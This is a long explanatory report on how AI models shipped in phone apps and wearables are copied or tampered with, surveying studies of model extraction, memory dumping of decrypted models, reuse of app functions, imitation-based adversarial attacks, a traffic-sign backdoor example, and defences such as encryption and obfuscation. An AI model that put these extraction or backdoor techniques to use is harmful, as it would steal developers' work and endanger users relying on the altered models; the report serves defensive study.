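# Protecting AI models on edge and wearable devices from tampering and theft

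## What runs on the device, and who can attack it

An edge device runs an AI model near its user or sensor, outside a data centre. Examples include phones, cameras, industrial sensors and medical monitors, as well as wearables such as watches, earbuds, rings and smart glasses. Developers train the model elsewhere and include it with the product or inside an app. Once the product or app ships, they no longer physically control the hardware that stores the model. Someone can then obtain a usable copy of the model, which researchers call model extraction or model stealing, or tamper with it by changing the model or the code around it without permission.

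The model consists of an architecture, which specifies the operations to run and their order, and weights, a large set of numbers learned in training. The weights are usually the expensive part to produce. Anyone who has both the architecture and the weights can run the model, and overwriting either can change what it computes.

### How much fits on a pair of glasses

In September 2026 the chip maker Qualcomm and PrismML, a start-up founded by Caltech researchers, showed a vision-language model (one that answers questions about images) running on smart glasses. The model has 2 billion weights and ran on a Snapdragon AR1 Gen 1, a processor Qualcomm designed for such glasses. It used 0.43 GB of memory and produced 15.36 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, while a 4-bit version used 1.66 GB and produced 7.44, according to 商傳媒's *智慧眼鏡AI輕量化再突破 高通攜PrismML實現1位元運算* (2026), a Taiwanese news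 item that relays another outlet's report. These figures come from the developer and have not been independently confirmed. The companies aimed the demonstration at hardware partners, and according to Cadena 3's *PrismML lanza modelos LLM para gafas inteligentes con tecnología Qualcomm*, nobody had yet announced glasses that use the model.

Qualcomm (2025) had already shown a generative model running on glasses alone, without a phone or the cloud, in June 2025, and called it a world first. Phones can run much larger models. In July 2026, PrismML (2026) released a model with 27.8 billion weights that it presents as the first of its size to run on a phone.

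Memory limits the size of the model a device can run. In Business Today's *Beyond the Smartphone*, Ziad Asghar, who heads Qualcomm's wearables business, said new glasses have 2 GB of working memory, whereas many older ones had 4 GB. The 4-bit version of the model would fill more than four fifths of the 2 GB, and the 1-bit version about a fifth.

Quantization shrinks a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. Training usually produces weights of 16 or 32 bits each. To quantize them, a developer splits the weights into groups, picks one scale *s* for each group, and replaces every weight *w* with a small whole number *q* such that *w* ≈ *s* × *q*. With 8 bits, *q* can take 256 values. In the "ternary" models that PrismML (2026) released in April, *q* is always −1, 0 or +1, which takes about 1.58 bits, and each group of 128 weights shares one 16-bit scale. The scale adds an eighth of a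 bit per weight, bringing the total to roughly 1.7 bits. This reduces a model with 8 billion weights from about 16.4 GB to about 1.75 GB.

A smaller file is quicker to steal, and in a format like this one, an attacker who overwrites a single scale changes 128 weights.

### One inference, step by step

*스마트폰 다음은 '몸에 붙는 AI'…퀄컴의 승부수* (안, 2026), a Korean news report, describes a video from Qualcomm's keynote in which a blind person asks a pair of glasses what colour an apple is and hears the answer. Asghar told the audience that this can run in flight mode. The model and everything else needed for the answer must therefore be on the device.

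*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI on phones, divides these systems into four layers: the input interface, the model file, the runtime and the hardware isolation. Smart glasses have broadly the same layers.

Before the model's weights are used, ordinary program code resizes the camera image, rescales its pixel values and packs them into the array of numbers that the model expects. An attacker who alters this code alters the model's answer, however well the developer has protected the model itself. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis et al., 2026), a systematic review of the field, describes an attack that injected code to change image parameters before inference. It worked on 81.56% of 320 apps that use ML Kit, Google's toolkit for adding models to apps.

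The model is stored on the device as a model file, which contains the architecture, the weights and the input and output formats, often with extras such as the list of labels. Most model files use one of a few standard formats, such as Google's LiteRT or Apple's Core ML, which makes them easy for an attacker to recognise. Unless the developer has encrypted the file, anyone who can read the storage can copy the whole model, and anyone who can write to the storage can replace it with a different one.

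Next the runtime, the software that executes models, loads the file into working memory. If the file is encrypted, decrypting it for use creates a readable copy in memory even though none exists in storage. A program with enough privileges can dump or overwrite that copy. This is why Huang and colleagues insist that protection must cover every form the model takes after it ships, including the loaded and converted ones.

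The runtime then assigns each operation to the hardware that suits it: the main processor, the graphics chip, or a neural processing unit (NPU), a circuit built for neural-network arithmetic. This puts weights and intermediate results in memory that the accelerator and its driver can access. The chip's power use, radio emissions and timing also vary with what it computes, and an attacker can measure these signals, which are called side channels. An attacker can also disturb the chip with a voltage dip or a laser pulse so that it computes or stores something wrong, which is called fault injection.

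The model outputs another array of numbers. Program code turns this array into the word "red", which a speech module reads aloud. An attacker can also tamper with the result at this stage, even when the model's output is correct. Anyone who can feed the model inputs and record its outputs can use the pairs to train an imitation.

By default, all of this happens in the part of the processor that the ordinary operating system controls. Many chips also offer a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor whose code and data the ordinary operating system cannot read or change. The common TEE on Arm chips is TrustZone, which splits the processor into a secure world and a normal world. A developer can put the whole model, only selected layers or weights, or none of it in the secure world, and any part left outside is as exposed as it would be without a TEE.

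### Telling whether a file is the right one

A TEE keeps other software out. Recognising a changed file takes different tools, which engineers have used for ordinary software for decades.

A hash is a short value that a program computes from a file. In practice, any change to the file, even of one bit, changes the hash. If the developer publishes the hash of a model file, a device can recompute it and check that the two match. But an attacker who can replace the file may also be able to replace the published hash. A digital signature solves this problem. The developer creates it from the hash and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed that exact file.

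An attacker can still target the public key and the code that does the checking. A device has to start from something it cannot check, called the root of trust, which is the small hardware-backed component on which all its other security checks rest. It is typically a key in permanent memory and a little code that the chip always runs first. This code verifies the next piece of software, which verifies the next, in a procedure called secure boot. The trusted computing base of a security claim is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the claim to hold. Designers try to keep it small because any flaw in it undoes the claim.

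Signing a model file does not prevent someone from copying it, and a check at load time does not protect the weights in memory afterward.

### Four attackers

Malicious software on the user's device, running as an ordinary app, normally cannot read another app's private files. If it exploits a flaw and gains the operating system's privileges, it can read and change nearly everything in the normal world, including storage and memory. Designers of TEEs mainly have this attacker in mind. The attacker can work remotely and on many devices at once, but cannot physically open them.

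A developer who wants to keep a model secret has to treat the device's owner as a possible attacker, although security engineering usually treats the owner as the person to protect. Owners can unpack an app, unlock the operating system, attach a debugger and query the model as often as they like, without needing to hide. Some products make such access easier. New Atlas' *Prism puts an eye-controlled Linux computer on your face* describes glasses from the start-up Raven Resonance that run Linux, process some tasks with local models and offer remote login for people who want to write their own software. This openness is good for the buyer, but it presumably makes any model that Raven does not isolate easy to reach.

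An attacker with laboratory equipment can use probes, oscilloscopes and lasers to reach places that software cannot, including the inside of a chip whose secure world has no known flaw. These attacks take skill and hours or weeks with the device. The attacker may well own the device legally, since a competitor can buy one and take it to a laboratory.

*Someone who controls the supply or update channel* can change the model before it reaches the user. They might do this at the developer's build server, at a factory or in an app store, or by stealing the signing key. The number of parties involved is growing. In June, Qualcomm (2026) launched Snapdragon START, a programme that offers brands ready-made modules, a full software stack and a network of manufacturers, so that an eyewear company can concentrate on design and experience. The wearer has to trust each of these parties that can write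 software onto the glasses. Signatures help against most outsiders, but they don't protect against anyone who holds the signing key.

Huang and colleagues instead classify attackers by whether they control the input, the model file or the execution. This also covers someone who never touches the device but puts a misleading object in front of its camera.

### Copying needs any device, tampering needs yours

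An attacker needs only one device to copy a model, and can buy it in a shop. They can take their time and buy another if the first one breaks. A single success yields the model that runs on every unit with the same version, however carefully other customers secure theirs, and the developer cannot get the copy back.

Tampering is harder to use against other people. Changing the model on one's own glasses usually hurts nobody else, so the attacker has to reach a particular victim's device or the channel that updates everyone's. Huang and colleagues give the example of an app that recognises traffic signs. The attacker extracts the model, builds in a backdoor (a hidden change that takes effect only when a chosen trigger appears in the input), puts the model back and then places triggers on real signs. The attacker can do nearly all the technical work at their own desk, but nobody comes to harm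 unless the altered app gets onto a driver's phone. An app store is one plausible route. Tsiatsikas and colleagues find backdoors especially worrying on phones because people can often download apps from third-party stores.

A device's holder may gain by tampering with it when a remote party relies on what it reports, such as an insurer that rewards exercise or a bank that accepts a face check. The remote party is then the victim. Remote attestation (a signed report of which software and model a device has installed) and proofs of execution (evidence that specified code ran and gave a stated output) are meant largely for that party.

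The two threats are connected, because an attacker with a copy of the model can work out in private which inputs will fool the original. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite REOM, a tool that converts the inference-only files found in apps back into a form that allows this kind of analysis. It converted 92.6% of 244 real models. Attacks that used the converted copies succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for attacks without access to the model's internals. So even a developer who isn't worried about the commercial loss from a stolen model may have a reason to keep it secret.

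Other developers have nothing to keep secret. PrismML releases its 27-billion-weight models under a free licence, so stealing them would be pointless. Users still need to know that the model on their device is the one PrismML released.

### What a data centre has that a watch lacks

When a model runs in the cloud, the phone sends a request and receives an answer. The model file, the computation and all the intermediate results stay on machines that the provider guards, so outsiders have access to little beyond the query interface. The provider can log queries, limit their number, cut off a suspicious customer and replace a faulty model in one place. A model that runs on the device loses nearly all of these protections, and an attacker can query it a million times offline, where the provider can't log or limit the queries.

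Developers accept this because answers come faster, the product works without a network, and the user's images and recordings can stay on the device. Tsiatsikas and colleagues argue that local inference narrows the attack surface to the device. That helps protect the user's data, but it is less reassuring for the model, because an attacker can get hold of the device.

Wearables make several of these difficulties worse. Any defence that needs extra memory or computation competes with the model for 2 GB of memory and a small battery. The least capable devices use microcontrollers, which are small, cheap processors with little memory, common in sensors and simple wearables. Machine learning on them is called TinyML. A survey of TinyML security by Huckelberry and colleagues, as summarised by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, found several standard protections computationally infeasible on these devices,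 including TLS, the usual encryption for network connections, and masking, which mixes random values into a calculation so that its side channels reveal less. Secure boot and hardware locks on reading out memory remained practical. How well a wearable can be defended therefore depends heavily on its hardware, which ranges from glasses that can run a language model to patches that can barely encrypt their own traffic.

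Most wearables also rely on a phone. At a trade fair in Barcelona in March 2025, Qualcomm (2025) showed an exercise assistant on glasses that pooled their processing power with a paired phone to run the models. Asghar expects the phone to remain the hub, 안 reports, and he told Business Today that one of the several devices a person wears will collect inputs from the others and pass them to whichever runs the AI. This gives an attacker more ways in, because the model may be on the phone, the input may come from a third device, and updates often arrive through a companion app. Even a maker that secures its own chip perfectly still depends on all of these. Some products instead connect to the cloud over their own Wi-Fi, which removes the phone as a weak point but means the wearable's own network connection has to be defended.

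Wearables are also small and easy to lose. People leave earbuds in taxis and watches in changing rooms, so a stranger can get physical access to the device without breaking into a building, as they would have to do to reach a server.

Tampering can do more harm when a model is used for health. Huang and colleagues describe a skin-cancer app that takes a photograph, runs a local model and returns a melanoma prediction with a referral to a dermatologist. If someone altered that model to miss certain lesions, a user with one of them would see a reassuring answer that looked just like a correct one. Privacy is at risk too. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite a study of activity recognition in which a server could tell which user a sample of movement data came from with up to 92% accuracy. Many devices trained the model jointly in that system, so the study shows how recognisable people's movements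 are, but not how much a thief could learn from one finished model.

### The evidence, and where it is thin

Claims about these attacks and defences rest on very different kinds of evidence. Surveys of shipped products count the models that could be copied, but usually not those that have been. A laboratory attack shows what is possible on the chip and model tested, but it may not work elsewhere. Tsiatsikas and colleagues studied more than 200,000 Android apps and report that methods that extracted models from memory or through side channels in a testbed often failed on real apps. Controlled tests of a defence measure its overhead and its strength against the attacks its designers thought to try. A security proof covers every attack that fits its assumptions but no others, so a proof that assumes the hardware works correctly doesn't cover an attacker who disrupts the chip with a laser. Engineering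 standards specify what manufacturers should build, but a given watch may not follow them.

Research is also uneven across threats. Tsiatsikas and colleagues searched Scopus for peer-reviewed work from 2019 to 2025. They mention 71 works in their introduction, but their selection table lists 61, of which 17 present attacks and 44 present defences. The other ten are probably the earlier surveys they discuss separately. Theft of intellectual property is the subject of 4 attack papers, about a quarter. The review's abstract puts it at half of the defence papers, but the discussion counts 27, which would be 61% of the 44. Inputs crafted to fool a model are covered by 6 attack papers and no defence papers. Integrity, the category that includes tampering, has 2 attack papers and 3 defence papers.

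There are only 17 attack papers, so each accounts for about six percentage points and "a quarter" is a rough figure. The search terms are a bigger source of error. The query for defences combined general words such as "defence" with "TEE", "obfuscation", "model protection" and "privacy-preserving", most of which relate to secrecy. It did not include "attestation", "integrity" or "signature", so the search may have missed papers on detecting a changed model, and the count of three is probably too low. Much of the relevant work on tampering comes from firmware and embedded systems researchers, who had no reason to write "on-device inference" in an abstract.

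## How often models are copied from shipped products

Developers usually cannot tell when someone has copied a model out of an app, because the copying happens on the thief's own phone, does not disrupt the app for other users, and leaves no server logs. Researchers have instead counted how many apps on the market contain a model that an outsider could copy or use with modest effort, which is easier to measure. These counts are good evidence that models are exposed, but only indirect evidence that they are stolen.

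### What researchers find when they unpack apps

An Android app comes as a package file that anyone can download and open with free tools, and the model is normally one of the files inside. Xu and colleagues extracted 211 models this way in 2019 from a collection of 16,500 Google Play apps, according to *SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, a 2024 review by Nayan, Guo and colleagues. Developers had encrypted 19.2% of those models and obfuscated 39.2% (disguised the files' contents to make them hard to interpret), leaving the rest readable.

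A larger study, *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020), collected 46,753 Android apps: 12,711 that Google Play labelled as trending or new, 2,192 from Tencent's app store and 31,850 from 360 Mobile Assistant, another Chinese store. Its program, ModelXRay, searched each app's compiled libraries for words such as "tensorflow" or "lstm" to identify apps that used machine learning. It then looked for model files by name, location and size, and classified each file as encrypted or unencrypted based on its bytes.

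The encryption test uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a file's bytes are. If the byte value *i* makes up a fraction *p*ᵢ of the file, the entropy is *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, summed over all 256 possible values. The maximum is 8, reached when every value is equally common. Good encryption produces bytes that look random, so an encrypted file scores very close to 8. The unencrypted models in one of the stores mostly scored between 3.5 and 7.5. Sun and colleagues set the threshold at 7.99 and ruled out compressed files, which can also score high.

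ModelXRay found models in 1,468 apps, 3.14% of the collection. In 602 of these (41%), the developer had not encrypted any models, so anyone who unpacked the app could copy them.

The 41% figure mostly reflects one store, 360 Mobile Assistant, which supplied 1,131 of the 1,468 apps. Developers had encrypted models in 66% of the apps there, but in only 26% of those on Google Play. Sun and colleagues suggest that developers in the Chinese stores may be more aware of security or face higher risks. But the choice of toolkit may matter more than the individual developer's caution, because some toolkits come with an encryption feature and others don't. In the same data, more than 79% of apps built on the toolkit of SenseTime, a Chinese supplier of face recognition, had encrypted models, compared with around 20% of those built on TensorFlow, Google's general-purpose framework.

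The share of unprotected models is higher than the share of unprotected apps, but the paper's percentage doesn't match its counts. It reports that 4,254 of 6,522 models, or 77%, are unprotected, but those counts give 65%. One digit of the total may be wrong, since 5,522 would give 77%.

ModelXRay also makes mistakes. In its developers' own test, it missed 30 of the 219 apps known to contain machine learning, or about one in seven. (The published miss rate is 6.8%, but this divides by all 438 apps in the test, half of which contained no machine learning.) *DeMistify* (Ren, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) later ran ModelXRay on a different set of apps and found that about 15% of those it flagged contained no machine learning. One cause was the search word "rnn", short for a type of neural network, which also occurs inside the unrelated name "PatternNode". The figure of 1,468 could therefore be off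 by a tenth or more. The 41% is probably more reliable, unless the errors fall mainly on protected or mainly on unprotected apps.

### What counts as protected

Ren and colleagues started with the 427,471 most-installed free apps on Google Play in September 2021. They used automatic analysis to pick out 2,207 that seemed to offer on-device machine learning. One person then inspected, installed and ran each one, which left 1,511. These apps contained 15,435 models, about ten per app.

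Ren and colleagues found encrypted models in only 5.6% of the 1,511 apps, while Sun and colleagues had found them in 26% of apps from the same store. The samples differ, since one is weighted towards popular apps and the other towards new ones. Ren and colleagues also had a separate category for custom formats that common software can't parse, which covered 67.8% of the apps. The remaining 26.5% stored their models in a readable standard format.

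About a quarter of these apps were exposed if a custom format counts as protection, but 94% were if only encryption counts, as it did for Sun and colleagues. The stricter definition seems better, because a custom format doesn't stop anyone from copying the file, and Ren and colleagues went on to show that it does little to stop them from using it.

### Why encrypting the file was not enough

An app has to decrypt its model before running it, which leaves a readable copy in memory. The device must therefore also store or fetch the key, and an attacker who owns the phone controls the hardware where all of this happens.

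To test how much this matters in practice, Sun and colleagues built a second program, ModelXtractor, which monitors a running app and searches memory for the decrypted model. They kept it simple to represent an attacker with some knowledge but no exceptional skill, and allowed two hours per app.

The researchers selected 82 of the 866 apps with encrypted models. They chose 23 at random from the 47 on Google Play and 59 from the 819 in the Chinese stores, where they favoured widely used models. Some apps would not install on the test phones, and many of the Chinese ones required a local phone number or bank account before they would run the model. That left 29 apps whose machine learning the researchers could trigger, and they recovered models from 18 of them.

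Eighteen out of 29 is 62%, although the paper says 66%. The abstract also wrongly presents the figure as the share of all protected apps that leak. Of the 82 apps the researchers selected, they succeeded with 22%. A determined attacker would probably succeed with a much larger share, since most of the failures were unrelated to encryption and would not have stopped someone with a Chinese bank account. But the 62% comes from a small sample that leaned toward popular models, and even a random sample of 29 would leave an uncertainty range of roughly 44% to 77%.

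Recovering the models was mostly easy. Sun and colleagues describe 15 of the apps in detail, and in 12 of them the decrypted model was still readable when the app freed the memory holding it. The developers had encrypted the model file but had not erased the decrypted copy from memory. Erasing it would have helped only a little, because an attacker can also read the copy before it is erased.

Some developers had done more to protect their models. One app used text recognition from Anyline and encrypted both the model and the code that ran it. ModelXtractor failed at first, but the researchers then found the decrypted model in a copy of the app's whole working memory. A lending app had encrypted each of its models, then encrypted the bundle containing them. A malware scanner left its model readable but encrypted the list of more than a thousand features that the model takes as input, without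 which the model is useless. The researchers recovered that list too. Extra layers slow an attacker down, but the app has to remove all of them before it can run the model.

Recovering a model from one app can expose it in many others, even well-secured ones, because app makers buy from the same few suppliers. Sun and colleagues found a single encrypted SenseTime model in 81 apps. It performs liveness detection, which checks that the camera sees a living person and not a photograph. Only 22% of the encrypted models were unique to one app. The models recovered in the 18 successful attempts appeared, with the same protection, in 347 apps, about 40% of the apps that used encryption.

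ModelXtractor failed on 11 of the 29 apps, and Huang and colleagues call model stealing "far from trivial" where developers use their own encryption methods and frameworks. Nayan and colleagues list 25 published methods of model extraction. Only ten have public code, and the researchers could reproduce eight of those. The eight include all three methods with public code that start from the app package, among them ModelXtractor's. The researchers reproduced two of the 14 methods that monitor signals inside the hardware, and 11 of the others had no public code. This fits the large study that Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite, in which testbed methods often failed on real apps. The evidence so far is strongest for unpacking the app, which is also the crudest approach.

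### Using a model without opening it

An attacker who only wants a model's answers does not need its weights. An app with an image model contains a function that takes in a picture and returns a result. Calling that function triggers the licence check, decrypts the model, prepares the image and runs the model. Anyone who can call it with their own pictures can therefore use the model, however the developer stored it.

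Ren and colleagues built DeMistify to reuse apps' models automatically. The program locates the libraries that handle the model, traces which parts of the app call them, and identifies the outermost functions an outsider would have to call, in what order and with what values. It then generates a script that makes those calls inside the real app on a real phone. The researchers counted an attempt as a success only if the results fully matched the app's own. By this standard, they could reuse the models of 1,250 of the 1,511 apps, or 82.7%.

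| How the app stored its models | Apps tested | Apps whose models Ren and colleagues reused |
|---|---|---|
| Readable standard format | 401 | 274 (68%) |
| Custom format | 1,025 | 940 (92%) |
| Encrypted | 85 | 38 (45%) |

(The rows add up to 1,252, two more than the total in the paper.)

DeMistify never has to interpret the model file, so its success depends on the code around the model. Models in a custom format were easier to reuse than readable ones, perhaps because custom formats tend to come with commercial toolkits, whose interfaces have to be tidy enough for thousands of customers to use. Encryption was associated with a lower success rate, but 85 apps is a small group, and developers who encrypt their models may well harden the rest of the app too. Renaming functions, a common form of obfuscation, did not protect the apps. DeMistify succeeded on 88% of apps with renamed functions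 and 76% of the others.

The 82.7% success rate excludes some of the harder cases. The automatic analysis found 2,207 apps, but 696 were excluded because they crashed, contained garbled code or offered no recognisable machine-learning service. DeMistify also assumes that common tools can open the app, which heavy packing can prevent. Counting every excluded app as a failure would lower the rate to 57%, but some of those apps had no model to steal, so a fair figure lies somewhere between 57% and 82.7%.

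The researchers examined 50 of the failures and named the limitations of their analysis tools as the primary cause, but their breakdown gives other reasons for 30 of the apps. Five had no model on the phone to reuse. For two, the researchers had no suitable input, because one app expected an electrocardiogram and the other expected data on road conditions. An attacker who wants to run a heart monitor's model needs realistic heart signals, which are harder to find than photographs of faces.

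A thief who reuses a model in this way has no copy of it, so they can't inspect or retrain the weights, and they have to keep the victim's app running somewhere. Ren and colleagues point out that the thief could run the app in a data centre and offer its answers to others as a service. The thief could also query the model without limit, which makes it easier to train an imitation. The researchers tested this on one task in one app, Ton, which had more than 100,000 installs and used a face-analysis toolkit from Google. They ran its smile detector on up to 24,000 celebrity portraits and trained an imitation on the answers. Then they altered pictures to fool the imitation and tried them on the original. The altered pictures fooled the original 11% of the time when the imitation was trained on 3,000 portraits, and 42% of the time when it was trained on 24,000.

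Ren and colleagues name ten of the apps whose models they reused, whereas Sun and colleagues kept theirs anonymous. The ten include the selfie editor BeautyPlus, a video-chat app, a document scanner and an app that takes a photograph at a hand gesture. For each app, the paper shows the original output next to the reused model's output, including details such as the coordinates of a face in the picture. These cases confirm that extraction works on products people have on their phones. But the researchers chose apps by popularity and had no use for the models afterward, so the cases don't show that anyone else has extracted and reused models this way.

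### Apple's encrypted format

iPhone apps are harder to collect, and researchers came to them later. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps*, gathered 2,907 of them up to September 2022 and found 1,883 models in 334 apps. The sample does not represent the whole store, because the researchers deliberately added apps that seemed likely to contain models. Among the 2,312 top-rated free apps that they began with, 190 had models, or 8%.

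Of the models in iPhone apps with a confirmed framework, 37% used Core ML, Apple's own framework, and 42% used TensorFlow or its mobile version. The TensorFlow models were in the same formats that are easy to read on Android, so an iPhone app is not automatically better protected than an Android one.

The study doesn't report a share of unprotected models to compare with the 41%. Hu and colleagues counted a model only if they could load it and run it on random data. An encrypted model would presumably have failed this check, so the 1,883 models counted are all ones that an outsider could load and run.

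Hu and colleagues describe Core ML models as "gray-box" because outsiders could see their structure but not their trained weights. For some models, however, the weights were readable in the Android version of the same app. The researchers matched the iPhone apps with their Android versions and found 332 models that were the same on both. In 62 of these cases, about one in ten of the Core ML models in the study, the developer had converted the model to Core ML for the iPhone but left the same weights in a readable Google format on Android.

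Some developers evidently know this. The researchers examined 226 iPhone models more closely and found that the Android app used an obfuscated or encrypted version of 24 of them and called a model in the cloud in place of another 34.

Core ML also offers real encryption, which Pastuszak, a security consultant, analyzed in January 2026. In *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*, Pastuszak (2026) reports that an unencrypted Core ML model can be extracted from the app and made to work elsewhere with some reverse engineering, so the "gray box" slows attackers but does not stop them.

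If the developer chooses encryption, Xcode, Apple's programming tool, encrypts the compiled model while building the app. It uses AES-128, a standard cipher in which the same 128-bit key encrypts and decrypts. The key is too long to guess by trying every possibility. It is stored on Apple's server rather than in the app, and the phone fetches it when the user first opens the app. The request identifies the key, the model and the developer's team. FairPlay, Apple's copy-protection system, handles both the download and the decryption, using code that Apple has heavily obfuscated.

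This is an improvement on the Android apps in which ordinary app code did the decrypting. Someone who downloads and unpacks the package gets a file they can't read and no key. Large-scale copying of the kind ModelXRay simulates would yield no readable model from an app protected this way. Pastuszak tried to recover the key but failed.

Encryption kept the weights secret in Pastuszak's test, but he could still use the model and observe its behaviour. The app has to be able to query its model, so by attaching a debugger to the running app, he could send his own inputs and read the predictions. DeMistify exploits the same weakness on Android.

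His article is one person's account, and it describes no attempt to read the decrypted weights from memory. It is encouraging for developers who rely on the format that one skilled consultant failed to get the key, but a better-funded team might get further.

### What a copied model is worth

Sun and colleagues tried to estimate how much a stolen model is worth. A thief who would otherwise have bought a licence saves the fee. Face++, another Chinese supplier of face recognition, charged between $50,000 and $200,000 a year for unlimited offline use.

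A thief who would otherwise have trained a model saves the cost of developing it. The paper's example is a face model trained on 750,000 pictures. Labelling them at 1.2 cents each costs $9,000. Five engineers at a salary of $145,000 cost $725,000 for a year, and computing costs $38,040, enough for some storage and one rented graphics processor running around the clock. Salaries make up 94% of the $772,040 total, so halving the team would nearly halve the value of the model.

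The abstract mentions "millions of dollars". This example falls short of that figure, though a larger team could easily reach it. The paper describes its loss analysis as subjective and notes that it was done without inside knowledge of companies' costs.

It is also an estimate of what the thief saves, which may be quite different from what the owner loses. The owner still has the model and loses money only if customers leave or a rival undercuts the price. Sun and colleagues put the loss of a single app customer at $10,000 or more, the price of a pack of 10,000 online authorisations. None of these sums comes from an actual theft.

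Copying can also help criminals defeat identity checks, a harm that has little to do with the model's price. Liveness detection appeared in 872 of the 1,468 apps, or 59%, and more than 100 apps used on-device models for banking or loans. A lender may check an applicant by comparing a short video with the photograph on an identity card. Someone with a copy of the model can test fakes in private until one passes, then borrow in another person's name. The researchers also found six medical apps that may use such models to check patients' identity. These apps give access to information such as prescriptions and laboratory reports, and were downloaded more than 9 million times from 360 Mobile Assistant.

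### Signs that theft happens

These surveys come closest to evidence of real misuse in their findings on licences. A supplier such as SenseTime issues a licence file to each customer, and its toolkit checks that file before decrypting the model. Customers usually ship the file unprotected inside the app, so a rival could copy it and use the toolkit for free. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases in which apps from different companies carried the same licence. One of these licences appeared in apps from 12 companies.

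The researchers think there is a high chance that this is illegal use, and they may well be right. But a contractor who builds apps for a dozen clients, or a parent company with several subsidiaries, could produce the same evidence. Only the supplier could distinguish these cases from theft.

Before publishing, Sun and colleagues wrote to 12 major vendors whose apps had leaked models, including Google, Facebook, Tencent and SenseTime, and five replied. Of the four that shipped unencrypted models, one had not known that its models could leak, another had not realised what a leak could lead to, and two said they had no practical way to protect them. One of these two was waiting for hardware support. The other had found no product that would make reuse harder, and assumed that malicious users might eventually get some of the model data but could not do much with it. The fifth vendor had encrypted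 its models, but they leaked anyway. It began internal discussions and started working with security partners on stronger protection. In the paper's summary of these replies, no vendor mentions a theft that had already taken place. This is only weak evidence that there had been none, since a company has little reason to volunteer such news and may not know of a theft.

### Language models and wearables

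Nearly all the models in these counts are small and process images. The models in the iPhone study averaged 0.45 MB, and 83% were convolutional networks, which developers use mainly for images. Hu and colleagues examined the purpose of 420 models and found 332 for vision and only 23 for text, 20 of which just identified the language of a text. The model that Qualcomm and PrismML showed on smart glasses is about a thousand times as large as the average model in the iPhone study.

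No one has published a comparable count for language models. A July 2026 survey by Huang and colleagues still lists generative AI on devices as a direction for future research. Of the ten model-stealing methods the survey describes, only ArrowMatch targets a large language model. It attacks a scheme that splits the model between a trusted execution environment and ordinary memory.

There is little reason to expect language models to be safer than other models once they are on the phone, because the runtime needs usable weights in memory for any model. But a survey that unpacks app packages would probably miss many language models, and DeMistify also assumes that the model comes with the app. Developers have good reason to keep gigabytes of weights out of the app package, and Pastuszak mentions size as an argument for downloading the model after the first launch. Sun and colleagues already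 found 109 apps that contained machine-learning libraries but no model, and concluded that these apps download it later.

The surveys don't cover wearables, because they sampled phone apps. Hu and colleagues collected only iPhone apps, although Core ML also runs on Apple's watches. Researchers can't download the software inside earbuds or a ring in bulk from an app store. It may be harder to obtain than an app, or easier to read once someone opens the device, depending on whether the maker has locked the chip's memory.

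To count the language models on phones, researchers would have to install each app, let it download its model and examine the download. Sun and colleagues considered this for their study but rejected it as impractical for tens of thousands of apps.

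## Encryption, obfuscation and watermarks in software

Developers can protect a model in software, without special chip features, by encrypting the model file, disguising its contents, tying it to one app, or marking it so that they can recognise copies. These defences work on almost any phone, but they all run on a device that the attacker may control.

Tools for recovering encrypted models from memory have improved since ModelXtractor in 2020. For *THEMIS* (2025), Huang, Zhang and colleagues collected 403 Google Play apps containing 1,366 models in TFLite, the format now called LiteRT. Developers had encrypted only 21 of these models. ModelXtractor's method recovered 7 of the 21, and the researchers' own recovered 19. The older method often missed the description of a model's inputs and outputs, without which the model was unusable. The newer one also records the calls an app makes while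 it runs and takes the missing description from them. The sample is small, but the result suggests that encryption alone is becoming less of an obstacle.

### Disguising the model file

*ModelObfuscator* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2023) presents a program that obfuscates TFLite models without changing their outputs. The program alters both the model file and the runtime library that executes it. The library still performs the original computation, but the file no longer describes it correctly.

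The program makes five changes:

- It gives every layer a random name. The name "Conv2D", which tells an attacker that a layer performs a standard image operation, might become "Tozwyu". The 510 layers in the researchers' test models had 50 names between them before this step and 510 afterward.
- It moves the weights out of the file and into the library's compiled code. A layer that computed *Y* = σ(*W*ᵀ*X* + *b*), with *W* and *b* readable in the file, becomes *Y* = *g*(*X*), and only the compiled code defines *g*.
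- It writes false output sizes for the layers.
- It adds connections between layers that have nothing to do with each other.
- It inserts extra layers that have no effect on the answer.

Zhou and colleagues tested the program on ten models, including a fruit recogniser and a skin-cancer detector from Android apps. The disguised models gave exactly the same outputs as the originals on 1,000 random inputs. They also tried five tools that attackers could use to analyse a model. Each tool worked on at least eight of the ten original models, but none worked on any model with all five changes.

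Any single change stopped four of the five tools. The fifth, Smart App Attack, searches the internet for a public model that resembles the one in the app, which an attacker can then use to prepare inputs that fool the app's model. Hiding the weights reduced its successes from eight to two. The other changes had no effect on their own, and only the combination stopped it completely.

With 20 false connections and 20 extra layers, the models took about 1% longer to run and used about 20% more memory. The apps would also grow by 3.2 to 59.8 MB, because each renamed layer needs its own code in the library. Zhou and colleagues ran the tests on a workstation, so the results on a phone may differ. For nine of the ten models, the extra memory was about 10 to 18 MB regardless of the model's size, so the percentage increase would probably be lower for a much larger model. The tests did not include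 a language model.

With 20% more memory, ModelObfuscator reduced average structural similarity to 0.74, where 1 means that the disguised structure is identical to the original. Reaching 0.67 took 30 false connections and 30 extra layers, and that many extra layers increased memory use by about a third. Even then, a large model that estimates depth from photographs kept a similarity of 0.92. In their survey, Huang and colleagues pair the 0.67 with the 20% memory increase, but the two figures come from different settings.

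Microcontrollers can't spare this much memory. Huckelberry and colleagues also found obfuscation computationally infeasible on them, according to Tsiatsikas and colleagues.

### Watching the disguised model run

The tools in this test mostly analyse the model file, but an attacker can also observe the model while it runs. A year later, the same group showed that this reverses most of the obfuscation. *DynaMO* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes DLModelExplorer, an attack program that is run on a model and library taken from an app.

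The library uses each layer's name to find the code that runs it, so an attacker can follow a random name to the right code as easily as a meaningful one. That code passes the layer's weights through a standard function, which attackers can recognise because TFLite's source is public. DLModelExplorer attaches a routine to this function to save the weights as they pass through.

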